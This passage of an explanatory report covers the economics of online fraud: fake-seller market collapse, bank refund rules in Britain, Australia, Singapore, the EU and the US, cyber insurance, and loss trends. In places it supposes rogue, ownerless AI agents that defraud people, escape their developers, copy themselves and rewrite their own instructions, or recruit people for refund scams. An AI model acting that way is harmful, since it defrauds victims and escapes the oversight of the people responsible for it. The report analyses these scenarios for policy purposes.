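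The same can happen when genuine online sellers compete with fake ones. Suppose a handmade lamp is worth $100 to a buyer, and fake sellers take the money and send nothing. There are 90 genuine sellers with one lamp each. A lamp costs $55 to make for 30 of them, $80 for another 30, and $88 for the last 30. Buyers know how many sellers are fake but not which ones, so they will pay $100 multiplied by the share of sellers who are genuine.

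| Stage | Genuine sellers | Fake sellers | Most a buyer will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90 | 10 | $90 |
| The number of fakes doubles | 90 | 20 | $82 |
| Sellers with costs of $88 leave | 60 | 20 | $75 |
| Sellers with costs of $80 leave | 30 | 20 | $60 |

The market settles there because the remaining genuine sellers still earn $5 a lamp. Ten more fakes have driven out 60 honest sellers. The fakes' income rises by $300, from $900 to $1,200. The lost sales would have created $960 of value, the difference between what those 60 lamps were worth to buyers and what they cost to make. A crime survey could find the stolen $300 but would miss this lost value.

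With 30 fakes at the start, the price falls to $75 and two groups of honest sellers leave at once. Buyers will then pay only $50, so the last honest sellers leave too and trade stops. The fakes then earn nothing either, which gives a rogue AI population some reason to limit its numbers. But agents that do not coordinate would each gain by joining while the market lasted.

For curl, the burden fell on the maintainers' attention. The maintainers, who received the reports, withdrew before honest reporters had given up on them.

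### How many people stay away

Surveys suggest that fear of fraud keeps many people from using some online services. In 2015 the US government surveyed about 41,000 households, and 45% of those that used the internet said that worries about privacy or security had stopped them from doing something online in the past year, such as banking, shopping or posting on social networks. For financial transactions alone, the figure was 29%. The question combined fraud with other worries, such as companies collecting personal data, and avoiding one purchase is a much smaller loss than giving up online shopping.

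*Measuring the Influence of Perceived Cybercrime Risk on Online Service Avoidance* (Riek, Böhme and Moore, 2016) used a 2012 European survey to compare people's fears of cybercrime with the online services they said they used. People who saw a greater risk were less likely to bank, shop or use social networks online, and those who had experienced cybercrime saw more risk. Comparing fears with reported use gives better evidence than asking people why they stayed away, but people who rarely use the internet may fear it more because it is unfamiliar.

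In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, about eight in ten Americans said they generally did not answer their mobile phone when an unknown number called. Doctors' offices and delivery drivers therefore have trouble reaching them, although most people said they would listen to a message.

### Restoring trust

Markets and projects can reopen if they can separate good offers from bad. In the lamp example, the marketplace could hold each payment until the lamp arrived. Fake sellers would earn nothing, and buyers would again pay close to $100. Even after a $3 fee, all 90 genuine sellers could make a profit. This works for lamps because the buyer can easily see whether one has arrived. It would not help a project like curl, where checking each report takes a lot of work. Such a project could ask new reporters for a refundable deposit, though that would put off honest people with little money.

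Digital signatures let a reader check that a message came from the holder of a particular key, so an agent cannot pose as a known contributor unless it steals that person's key. But an agent can create its own key, and a stranger's signature doesn't show whether the stranger is honest.

Reviews and past contributions provide evidence that someone online can be trusted, but honest newcomers have none. Suppose a new seller has to sell $80 lamps for $60 until 20 buyers have left good reviews. Entering the market then costs the seller $400. If rogue agents made false reviews so common that buyers wanted to see 50 good ones, entry would cost $1,000, and some honest sellers would never start.

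## Who pays for online fraud and intrusion

Laws, contracts and bank policies can shift the loss of stolen money from the victim to someone else, and they differ widely between countries and kinds of theft. Fraud also costs honest new sellers money, because they have to charge less until buyers trust them, and no bank will refund that loss.

### Following one stolen payment

Suppose a thief copies a card number and spends £1,000 in an online shop. The cardholder did not approve the payment, so the bank refunds it. The bank can usually take the £1,000 back from the shop, which has already sent the goods. If the shop asked for an extra check, such as approval in the bank's app, the bank normally bears the loss. The shop or bank can deduct its loss from taxable profit, so at a tax rate of 25%, taxpayers bear £250. The rest comes out of profits or raises prices for other customers.

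Suppose someone sees a fake advertisement for a motorcycle on a social network, takes a call from the "seller" and transfers £1,000. This is authorised payment fraud, and in much of the world the victim bears the whole loss. In Britain, the victim's bank has to refund the money, minus an optional excess of up to £100, and can recover half the refund from the bank that received the payment. If the victim's bank deducts the full excess, the victim loses £100 and each bank loses £450. The social network and the phone company pay nothing.

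Who pays can depend on a small difference in the thief's method. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish woman selling something online who received a link to a fake bank website from a supposed buyer. She entered her login details there, and the thief transferred about €700. The court ruled in October that her bank had to refund her immediately, even if she had been grossly negligent. The bank can try to recover the money from her later, but it must prove the negligence. If the thief had instead persuaded her to make the transfer herself, this right to a refund would not have applied.

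British payment fraud losses are shifting towards authorised fraud. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), authorised fraud losses rose by 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, while unauthorised fraud losses fell by 2% to £343.5 million. Victims of authorised fraud got back 65% of the money and lost about £110 million. Rogue agents that are better at persuading people than at defeating bank security would further increase authorised fraud's share of losses.

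### The rules in five places

Britain's scheme began in October 2024. It covers individuals, very small firms and charities, up to £85,000 per claim, and banks normally have to pay within five business days. A bank can refuse if the customer was not careful enough, for example by ignoring a relevant warning, unless the customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The scheme excludes payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

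Australia's Scams Prevention Framework also gives duties to phone companies and large digital platforms. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) describes penalties of up to A$50 million per breach. Banks will have to monitor transactions, platforms will have to verify advertisers, and phone companies will have to stop certain scam calls. Most of these duties start on 31 March 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework* by ASIC, the regulator responsible for the banks.

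In May, the Australian Treasury's *Internal Dispute Resolution under the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) proposed automatic refunds for verified losses below A$3,000, with the regulated firms involved splitting the cost equally. For larger losses, only firms that broke their duties would pay, again in equal shares. They could not reduce their share by blaming an unregulated firm. The framework leaves out dating apps and online marketplaces, as the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework* notes, so if a romance scam started on a dating app, the bank could end up paying for the app's failure too. The refund proposal is not yet binding.

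Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, sets out in order who bears the loss from certain phishing scams. If the bank failed in a listed duty, such as sending immediate payment alerts, it bears the full loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block a fraudulent text message, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim pays. The framework does not cover payments that victims authorised themselves.

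The European Union is about to replace its payment rules. A European Parliament committee approved the new ones on 1 December 2026, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Banks would have to refund customers deceived by somebody posing as their bank, usually within 15 business days. A payment firm without adequate fraud controls would bear its customers' losses in full, PYMNTS reports. In certain cases, platforms would have to repay banks that had refunded victims, according to one of the Parliament's negotiators, cited in Agence Europe's *Payment services*. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after they enter into force (PwC Legal, 2026), which means about autumn 2028.

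American law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers to $50 if they report a stolen card or password within two business days. It gives them no general right to a refund for a transfer they made themselves, though some still get their money back. PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026) found full recovery to be 22 percentage points more common among victims who report to banks than among those who report elsewhere. Part of this gap may reflect the kind of scam, since people whose cards were stolen are especially likely to call their bank.

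The table shows who would bear most of a $1,000 loss if the money went by bank transfer to an account in the same country. In the first two cases, the victim makes the transfer.

| Place | Fake investment advertisement | Caller posing as the victim's bank | Thief uses a phished password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | both banks, half each | both banks, half each | victim's bank |
| Australia, if the refund proposal takes effect | regulated firms involved | regulated firms involved | usually the bank |
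| Singapore | victim | victim | bank or phone company if it failed in its duties, otherwise victim |
| EU, under the new rules | victim, unless the bank's controls were inadequate | victim's bank | victim's bank |
| United States | victim | victim, though some banks refund | victim's bank |

### What mandatory refunds did in Britain

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, found that authorised fraud was about 21% lower in the first year of the regulator's reimbursement scheme than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%. For claims within the scheme's scope, the share is 97%, according to the regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. Banks and other payment firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration,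 so the measured benefit exceeded the cost by £17–29 million a year.

That margin could easily disappear. Losses on payments abroad, which the scheme does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the scheme caused all of that increase, and if scams that victims had not yet reported fell as much as the others, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the true benefit is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the scheme.

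All the firms came under the rules at once, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that the scheme worked is that fraud fell most at the firms with the highest rates of it. The five firms that had received the most fraudulent payments relative to their size cut that rate by 52–94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. However, unusually high rates tend to fall towards the average anyway. The improvement also may not have lasted, since Business Quarter's figures show 25% more cases in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Some of those cases may be older scams, because cases are counted when banks close them and some investment scams take more than a year to surface. But 69% were purchase scams, which victims usually notice sooner.

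Banks also worry that people who expect a refund will stop being careful. Frontier Economics found no evidence of this. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution and 0.5% because the customer had invented the fraud. But the worry remains largely untested, because only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme in January 2025 and it could not have made the rest less careful. Banks also said the caution standard was hard to apply, so some careless customers probably got refunds.

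The £100 excess is meant to keep customers careful, but it does so mainly for small payments. It is 14% of the average loss from a purchase scam in early 2026, about £690, and only 0.5% of a £20,000 loss from an investment scam.

Australia's proposal has no excess and no caution standard, and Gilbert + Tobin warn that it could act as a "honeypot" for small scams. Cheap AI conversation would make this worse, because an agent could recruit people to send it A$2,900, claim a refund and share the proceeds. A thousand successful claims would cost the firms A$2.9 million, and each would fall below the limit for a full investigation. National Seniors Australia, however, argues that the A$3,000 limit is far too low, since Britain's is about A$161,000.

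### Why those who could prevent harm often don't

Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that security fails at least as often because of bad incentives as because of bad design, and that it tends to be poor where the people who could prevent an attack do not bear its cost. In their example, American banks had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure and blame the customer. The British banks became careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security.

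Britain's current rule applies the argument to receiving banks. Before 2024, a bank that let a thief open an account generally lost nothing when victims paid into it. Now it pays half of each refund. If access to receiving accounts is the limit on AI scammers' income, making these banks pay could be the most useful part of the scheme.

But splitting the loss also weakens each company's incentive to prevent it. Suppose a A$40 check prevents A$100 of losses that a bank, a phone company and a platform would share equally. Each would save only about A$33, so none would pay for the check alone.

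Owners of infected devices have even less reason to act. A hijacked TV box might add $7 a year to its owner's electricity bill while helping agents steal $50 from strangers. Spending $30 to clean it would be worthwhile for society as a whole but not for the owner. The manufacturer could fix many boxes at once with a software update, but buyers can't see how secure a box is, so a company that spends an extra $5 per box on security may lose sales to a cheaper rival. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is meant to change this. It requires makers of most connected products to provide security updates for at least five years, but its main requirements only apply from December 2027 and won't fix the boxes already in people's homes.

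Platforms can profit from fraud. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta banned advertisers only when its software calculated at least a 95% probability of fraud. The company called the 10% estimate rough and overly inclusive.

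Suppose an advertisement earns a platform $100 and, if fraudulent, costs victims $1,000. A platform that had to refund the victims would reject the advertisement once the chance of fraud passed 10%, rather than 95%. It would also reject many honest advertisers, just as cautious shops turn away honest customers.

UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, wants technology and phone companies to contribute, which would reduce the banks' own costs. Its figures show that 58% of authorised fraud cases started on online platforms and 16% on phone networks, but each accounted for 33% of the money lost. Assuming refunds were proportional to losses, platforms would have owed about £34 million for the first half of 2026 if they had paid half the refunds for scams that started with them.

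A hacked company has no equivalent of a bank refund. It pays for its own clean-up and can rarely sue the software maker, whose licence usually excludes liability. Its suppliers and customers also bear some of the loss. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped production and hurt many small suppliers. The British government then guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company, which taxpayers would have to cover only if the company failed to repay it.

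### Who loses most

In the FTC's complaint data, younger adults are more likely than older ones to report losing money, but people over 70 who report a loss typically lose more. In the largest cases, victims can lose their life savings with no working years left to replace them.

Complaint data rarely record income or disability. A £690 loss that would annoy somebody with £20,000 in savings may be next month's rent for somebody with none. Even a £100 excess or a five-day wait for the refund could leave that person short. In a 2020 survey by the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a British charity, 23% of people who had experienced mental health problems said they had been victims of an online scam, compared with 8% of other people. Some of the difference may be because being scammed damages people's mental health.

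Frontier Economics lists distress, anxiety, shame and loss of trust among the harms to victims. A refund does not undo these harms, and shame may keep people from asking for one. Only half of the victims in the British regulator's survey had asked for their money back.

Small firms often lack both the legal protection given to consumers and the resources of large companies. Britain's refund scheme covers firms with fewer than ten employees, subject to financial limits, so a company with 15 may have no right to a refund after paying a forged invoice. In the United States, the $50 liability limit protects consumer accounts but not business accounts.

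Protection also varies between countries. In Ireland, where victims of authorised fraud do not yet have a general right to a refund, the share of people who said they had fallen victim to fraud rose from 3.9% in 2019 to more than 10% in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026). Poorer countries may lose more relative to their income. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's 2024 survey suggested that Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa each lost more than 3% of national income to scams, but these figures deserve little weight because the alliance's worldwide total then fell from about $1 trillion to $442 billion in a year. The concern is still reasonable, since a victim may have nobody to claim from where regulators are weak and people use instant mobile payments.

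### When the offender has no owner

A court can imprison a human thief, seize their assets and order them to repay victims, but it can't imprison an AI agent that nobody controls. The authorities could freeze the agent's cryptocurrency, but other copies would keep operating, and the threat of punishment would not deter them.

Theft by ownerless AI agents would change less for most victims than it seems, since police already catch few online thieves who work from abroad. The larger effect would be on prevention. Arresting a gang can end its operation, but with ownerless agents the law could pressure only the people who released them, supplied them or failed to stop them.

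| Who might pay | What they could do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever lost control of the agent | contain it before running it | hard to identify and often unable to pay |
| Developer of the model | make misuse harder before release | cannot recall an open-weight model or control how others alter it |
| Cloud companies | check customers and close accounts | would have to monitor everybody, while agents could move to household devices |
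| Device owners | update or discard the device | rarely know about the infection |
| Device makers | supply updates for longer | some are abroad or no longer exist |
| Banks | stop payments and close receiving accounts | pay for other companies' failures and may refuse customers who look risky |
| Platforms and phone companies | remove advertisements and block calls | would also block honest users |
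| Taxpayers | compensate victims from a public fund | gives nobody a new reason to prevent theft |

Making the person who released the agent pay seems fairest, but the damage could far exceed what that person owns. If a hobbyist with $50,000 released an agent whose copies stole $10 million, victims would recover at most half a cent per dollar. The threat of losing $50,000 would also be too small to make the hobbyist take precautions in proportion to the harm. A large AI company could pay much more if the agent were traced to it. Investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI, but they might not be able to trace an agent that had been copying itself for two years and running on an altered open-weight model.

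Product liability would not help most scam victims either. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Banks are the easiest to hold liable for fraud losses because they are identifiable and solvent, and they handle the payment. But they can stop only payments that pass through them. Under Britain's refund scheme, a victim who sends money to a cryptocurrency exchange, buys cryptocurrency and passes it to an agent has no right to a refund, and the agent can spend the cryptocurrency without a bank account. British losses on authorised payments to these exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, though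 the rise began before the scheme did.

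## Whether endemic automated attacks can be insured

A company can buy insurance against losses it couldn't recover from a bank or from whoever released the agent. The insurer collects premiums from many clients and pays the few who suffer a loss. This spreads the cost of attacks without reducing it, and it works only for some kinds of loss.

### What makes a loss insurable

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions for a risk to be insurable. Losses must be random and independent of one another, and the insurer must be able to estimate how often they happen and how much they cost. Total losses must have an upper limit. The premium must be acceptable to both the insurer and the client. Clients must not cause losses deliberately or grow careless because they are insured, which is known as moral hazard.

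Steady attacks on separate small companies would meet most of these conditions, but one attack that hit many clients at once would not. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each client has a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. These numbers are close to the 2025 figures in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026), when American insurers received about one claim per 100 cyber policies and claims at the insurer Coalition averaged $116,000. The expected total loss is $10 million a year whether or not the clients' losses are linked, but links between them greatly affect how far the actual total can vary from that figure.

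| How the losses are linked | Ordinary year | Very bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $8–12 million | about $13 million |
| Independent within a year, but each client's chance is 0.5% in half of all years and 1.5% in the rest | about $5 million or about $15 million | about $19 million |
| Fully correlated, so everybody has a loss or nobody does | zero, in 99 years out of 100 | $1 billion |

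If losses are independent, the insurer needs only a few million dollars in reserve, so it can charge little more than $1,000 per policy plus its expenses. If losses are fully correlated, it needs about $1 billion. If investors want 5% a year for keeping that money available, the insurer has to collect another $50 million a year, which raises the price of each policy to about $6,000. Selling more policies doesn't help, because the possible loss grows as fast as the premiums.

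A rogue AI population would probably produce losses like those in the middle row. Agents would mostly attack companies one at a time, but a better open-weight model could make all the agents more successful in the same year. An insurer could survive that, because most policies last a year and it could raise prices at renewal.

Many unrelated break-ins can also become more expensive at the same time if victims have to wait for help with the clean-up. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reports that the Israeli security company Sygnia reached capacity in late October.

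American cyber insurers spent 53% of their premiums on claims in 2025. At that ratio, an expected loss of $1,000 costs about $1,900 to insure. A company that can afford frequent small losses would save money by paying for them itself and insuring only against large ones. If attacks became permanently twice as common, premiums would eventually double, so insurance would protect the company from an unlucky year but not from the general rise in attacks.

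### What falling prices show about risk

American cyber insurance premiums rose from $4.1 billion in 2020 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. Insurers were reacting to a surge in ransomware, and most of the growth came from higher premiums per policy. Dividing domestic insurers' premiums by their number of policies gives an average of about $690 in 2020 and $1,860 in 2022, although some clients may have bought more cover.

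Prices then fell. Total American premiums fell to $9.1 billion in 2024 and recovered only to about $9.5 billion in 2025. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* forecasts worldwide premiums of $16.4 billion in 2026, and estimates that prices fell by about 13% in 2025 and another 5% in 2026. Meanwhile, the American loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims, rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. Christopher Graham of the rating agency AM Best, quoted by Reinsurance News, contrasted this with the ransomware surge, when prices rose immediately.

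Falling prices show that insurers have money to spare and are competing for clients. They are also some evidence that ordinary claims remain manageable, but they don't show that attacks are becoming rarer or less costly. The higher loss ratio doesn't prove that attacks are becoming more frequent or costly either, since an 8% price cut alone would raise it from 48.7% to 53%.

The claims data are mixed. Hinton reports that the number of American claims rose by 20% in 2025 and the number of policies by 33%. Most of the new policies were small additions to other business insurance, and these probably produce fewer claims. Among the largest clients of the insurer Chubb, claims fell from 15 to 10 per 100 policies, but the average claim doubled to $4.4 million, so the expected cost per policy rose by about a third, from $330,000 to $440,000. Chubb's average claim from small and midsize companies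 fell in size.

Prices are an even worse guide to the risk of rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without one, and the insurer's records will look excellent. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) describes even the record ransomware losses after 2020 as mild compared with what insurers fear most, a single event that hits many clients.

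Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction* cites modelling by three insurance companies in which one malware attack costs insurers as much as a full year of worldwide premiums. Yet the reinsurance that insurers buy to share losses from such events fell in price by 32% in January 2026. The Royal Gazette's *Cyber cat price plunges after capacity oversupply* attributes the fall to an excess of money available for this business.

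Cyber insurance prices also don't reflect much of the fraud that rogue agents would commit, because standard policies often exclude or sharply limit cover for payments that scammers trick employees into making. Companies need separate crime insurance for those payments. Coalition has still warned that AI could raise cyber claims and premiums by making such fraud more frequent (Underhill 2026, *Coalition*).

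### War, infrastructure and AI exclusions

NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017, strongly influenced today's war exclusions. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for it. About 85% of the insured losses fell on property policies that neither explicitly included nor excluded cyberattacks, according to *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study for the Bank for International Settlements and the international association of insurance regulators.

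The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies for losses from a cyberattack. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck, and an appeals court agreed in 2023, holding that the exclusion did not apply to an attack on a non-military accounting software company, whoever was behind it. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could rule.

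Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, now requires its members to state in every policy whether it covers cyberattacks. Their cyber policies must also exclude losses from war and from certain state-backed cyberattacks that occur outside war. Currat and colleagues note that courts may not yet have tested the new wording.

An attack by agents that no state directs should fall outside these exclusions, so the insurer would have to pay. But it would be difficult to prove where the agents came from. Suppose a government's hackers release an agent against one country, and its copies are still breaking into companies elsewhere three years later. The insurer could argue that the attacks are still state-backed, and the victims could reply that nobody has given the agents an order in years. The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, which would be hard if the copies had rewritten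 their own instructions. Terrorism exclusions usually require a political or ideological purpose, and agents that stole money to keep running would not have one.

Infrastructure exclusions depend on what fails, regardless of who caused the failure. Cyber policies often exclude disruption from failures of electricity grids or undersea cables, so a company that lost business because agents had shut down the local grid would probably not be covered. Cover for the failure of a cloud company or other supplier is often limited to suppliers named in the policy.

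The new AI exclusions would mostly affect companies that lose control of an agent. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, which covers harm a policyholder does to others. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. Currat and colleagues report that most cyber policies do not yet exclude AI.

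A company hacked by rogue agents could therefore probably claim under its cyber policy, unless the policy defined an attack as something a person does. But a company whose agent escaped and harmed others might have no liability insurance for the damage, leaving victims to recover what they could from the company's assets.

Leung and colleagues warn that insurers could apply the phrase "arising out of" in Verisk's generative AI exclusion very broadly. If agents stole a shop's customer records and the customers sued, the shop's liability insurer might use the exclusion even though the shop had never used AI.

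### What insurers require and whom they cover

Insurers commonly require clients to use multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). They also ask for secure backups, software that monitors each computer for intruders, and checks on suppliers. Currat and colleagues think better security is the main reason the number of claims has stabilised. They do not measure how much each control contributes, and companies that meet the requirements are probably more careful in other ways.

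Insured companies have little incentive to do more than the minimum. Currat and colleagues' interviews suggest that insurers give little reward for security above a certain level. In the earlier example, a company that spent $300 a year to halve its 1% chance of a $100,000 loss would save its insurer an average of $500 a year. Without a discount, a fully insured company would have no financial reason to spend the $300. Another weakness of shared standards is that a flaw in protective software used by many clients could expose all of them at once.

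Security also changes faster than a yearly questionnaire can track. Hinton cites an estimate that in 2018 attackers took an average of 2.3 years to exploit a flaw, and that they now take about 10 hours. A client that honestly reports installing fixes within a week could still install them too late.

Most small companies have no cyber insurance. Swiss Re estimates that 5–10% of the smallest firms and 10–20% of other small and medium-sized ones have it, compared with 60–70% of large corporations. Few individuals buy it, so households depend mainly on refunds from their banks. In a 2024 survey that Currat and colleagues cite, the most common reason companies gave for not buying it was price (33%), while 26% did not know such insurance existed and 19% did not trust it.

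Claims data may add to the distrust. American insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without payment in 2024 and 9,941 with payment, according to the NAIC. Many of the unpaid claims may have been precautionary reports or losses too small for the policy to cover, so these figures don't show how often insurers reject valid claims.

AM Best warns in *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* that insuring many more small companies would help them but could make insurers' losses more correlated. Small companies often rely on the same few programs and cloud services.

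Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers only 1% of worldwide cyber losses, but the estimate depends on the unreliable claim that those losses exceed $1 trillion. At a 53% loss ratio, premiums of $16.4 billion would pay for about $8.7 billion of claims. That would cover 0.9% of losses if they total $1 trillion, or 8.7% if they total $100 billion. In both cases, the victims bear most of the losses themselves.

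### Whether governments should cover the largest losses

Governments could pay for disasters that are too large for private insurers. Currat and colleagues describe a layered system in which better security prevents some losses, private insurers and investors cover others, and the government helps only with losses above a set limit.

In the fully correlated example, private insurers might cover the first $100 million and the government the other $900 million. The insurers would pay an average of $1 million a year in claims and spend another $5 million a year keeping the money available. If the government charged them the $9 million a year it expected to pay in claims, the total would be $15 million a year. Each policy would then cost $1,500 instead of $6,000. The government can offer this because it can borrow after a disaster, whereas a private insurer has to pay investors to keep money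 ready. But taxpayers would bear the risk that the disaster came early or that the government had underestimated its likelihood.

If the government charged nothing, each policy would cost $600, less than the client's average loss of $1,000. Taxpayers, including the owners of uninsured small firms, would pay the rest. Clients would also have less reason to protect themselves. Currat and colleagues would limit this moral hazard by making private insurers keep part of the risk and requiring strong security from anyone who benefits.

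Existing public insurance schemes mostly cover terrorism. Britain's Pool Re covers physical damage from cyber terrorism if the scheme and the government certify the attack. The American programme also requires certification, and its law refers to acts by individuals trying to coerce the public or the government. Neither scheme would cover losses caused by agents that stole money and computing power for themselves.

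The case for a new scheme is also weaker while private insurers have money to spare. Currat and colleagues think a lack of demand explains more of the gap in cover than a lack of supply. A government guarantee for rare disasters would do little for a shopkeeper who doesn't know cyber insurance exists. It would also pay for very little in the nuisance scenario, where most losses would be small and frequent. Lowering the threshold for payouts enough to include these losses would create a permanent subsidy, much of which would go to companies with poor security.

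## Whether cybercrime losses have outgrown the digital economy

Insurance gives no protection against a general rise in losses, so their growth rate matters. People reported $1.1 billion of internet crime losses to the FBI in 2015 and $20.9 billion in 2025. Those totals alone don't show that the internet became more dangerous, because people also moved much more of their money and business online. If losses and online spending both double, the loss per dollar spent online stays the same.

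The loss ratio allows for this growth:

loss ratio = losses in a year / value exposed to loss in that year

Suppose thieves take $100 million from $100 billion of online sales, or 10 cents per $100. If losses then grow by 20% a year and sales by 7%, the ratio of losses to sales grows by about 12% a year (1.20/1.07) and doubles in about six years. By then, losses have nearly tripled to $299 million and sales have grown to $150 billion, so thieves take 20 cents per $100. The ratio does not have to be adjusted for inflation, which raises both amounts.

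The loss rate depends heavily on what counts as "value exposed". According to The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags stable fraud rates but rising losses*, European payment fraud was about 0.002% of the value of all payments in 2024. That is a fifth of a cent per €100, while card fraud worldwide costs about six cents per $100. The European total includes bank transfers, and large transfers between companies lower the ratio. The reported ratio stayed at 0.002% from 2022 to 2024 while losses rose from €3.4 billion to €4.2 billion, but rounding could hide a change, since anything between 0.0015% and 0.0025% rounds to that figure.

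### Losses reported to the FBI

The table compares totals from the FBI's *2019 Internet Crime Report* and *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) with rounded official estimates of American online retail sales.

| Year | Reported losses | Losses in 2025 dollars | Online retail sales | Losses per $1,000 of online sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion | $340 billion | $3 |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | $5.2 billion | $800 billion | $5 |
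| 2023 | $12.5 billion | $13.2 billion | $1,120 billion | $11 |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $20.9 billion | $1,230 billion | $17 |

The ratio of reported losses to online sales rose more than fivefold in ten years, doubling about every four years. Online sales are an imperfect measure of what people could lose, since victims of investment scams lose savings rather than shopping money. But reported losses grew by 34% a year, and few of the things people could lose grew that fast in value. Cryptocurrency is the main exception. Complaints that mentioned it accounted for $11.4 billion of the 2025 losses. Without those complaints, the 2025 ratio is still almost $8 per $1,000 of online sales, more than twice the 2015 ratio for all complaints.

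The number of complaints rose from 288,000 to just over a million, about as fast as online sales. The ratio rose because the average loss per complaint grew from about $3,800 to $20,700. This average understates what victims lose, because many people who complain have lost nothing. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) reports that only about 256,000 of the 860,000 complaints in 2024 involved a loss, an average of about $65,000 each. The article gives a lower average of $19,372 per victim because it divides the losses by all complaints.

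Some of the increase may come from changes in reporting and checking. Around 2014, FBI staff reviewed every reported loss above $100,000 and excluded those that the complaint did not support. In the 2025 report, the FBI writes only that analysts review complaints "as appropriate", so looser checks could have raised the total. People outside the United States also reported almost $1.6 billion of the 2025 losses. Under-reporting distorts the trend only if the share of losses that victims report changes, and that share would have to be five times as large as in 2015 to explain the whole rise in the ratio.

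### Card fraud

Card fraud fell relative to spending from 2022 to 2024. Losses were 6.81 cents per $100 in 2022 and 6.58 cents in 2023, according to *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide in 2023* from the Nilson Report, a card industry newsletter. They fell to 6.43 cents in 2024, according to *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). American cards accounted for 26% of worldwide card volume in 2024 and 42% of fraud losses, which implies losses of about 10 cents per $100 on American cards and 5 cents on all others.

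British figures cover a longer period. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) reports gross losses, including money that banks later recovered, and counts each defrauded card as a separate case.

| British cards | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | £618 million | £595 million |
| Losses per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |
| Cases | 1.8 million | 3.8 million |
| Average loss per case | £339 | £158 |
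| Attempted fraud that banks stopped | £986 million | £1,333 million |

The loss ratio fell by about a third, but the number of cases per pound spent rose by nearly half. Banks refund almost all of these losses, but in each case the cardholder still has to report the fraud, cancel the card and wait for a new one. Fraud could therefore have taken up more of cardholders' time even though the loss ratio fell.

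Australia is a partial exception. Its card fraud rate rose by 12% in 2024, to 7.9 cents per $100, because of online purchases from foreign shops, according to AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jan - Dec 2024*. AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* shows that such purchases made up 3% of card spending and 52% of fraud in the 2025 financial year. Fraud on online purchases from Australian shops meanwhile fell to a record low of 7.5 cents per $100, about a fourteenth of the foreign rate. Australian defences seem to work well against fraud on domestic purchases but do little to prevent it on purchases from foreign shops.

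### Scams in which the victim pays

Losses from investment scams grew much faster than online activity. These scams were not among the three costliest categories in the FBI's *2018 Internet Crime Report*, but by 2025 they made up 41% of all reported losses. Losses from fake technical support grew even faster, from $54 million in 2019 to $2.1 billion in 2025. The next table shows changes since 2023, a period in which American online sales grew by about 10%.

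| Type of crime reported to the FBI | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake technical support | $0.92 billion | $2.13 billion | +131% |
| Posing as a government official | $0.39 billion | $0.80 billion | +102% |
| Investment fraud | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +89% |
| Romance scams | $0.65 billion | $0.93 billion | +42% |
| Redirected business payments | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | +3% |

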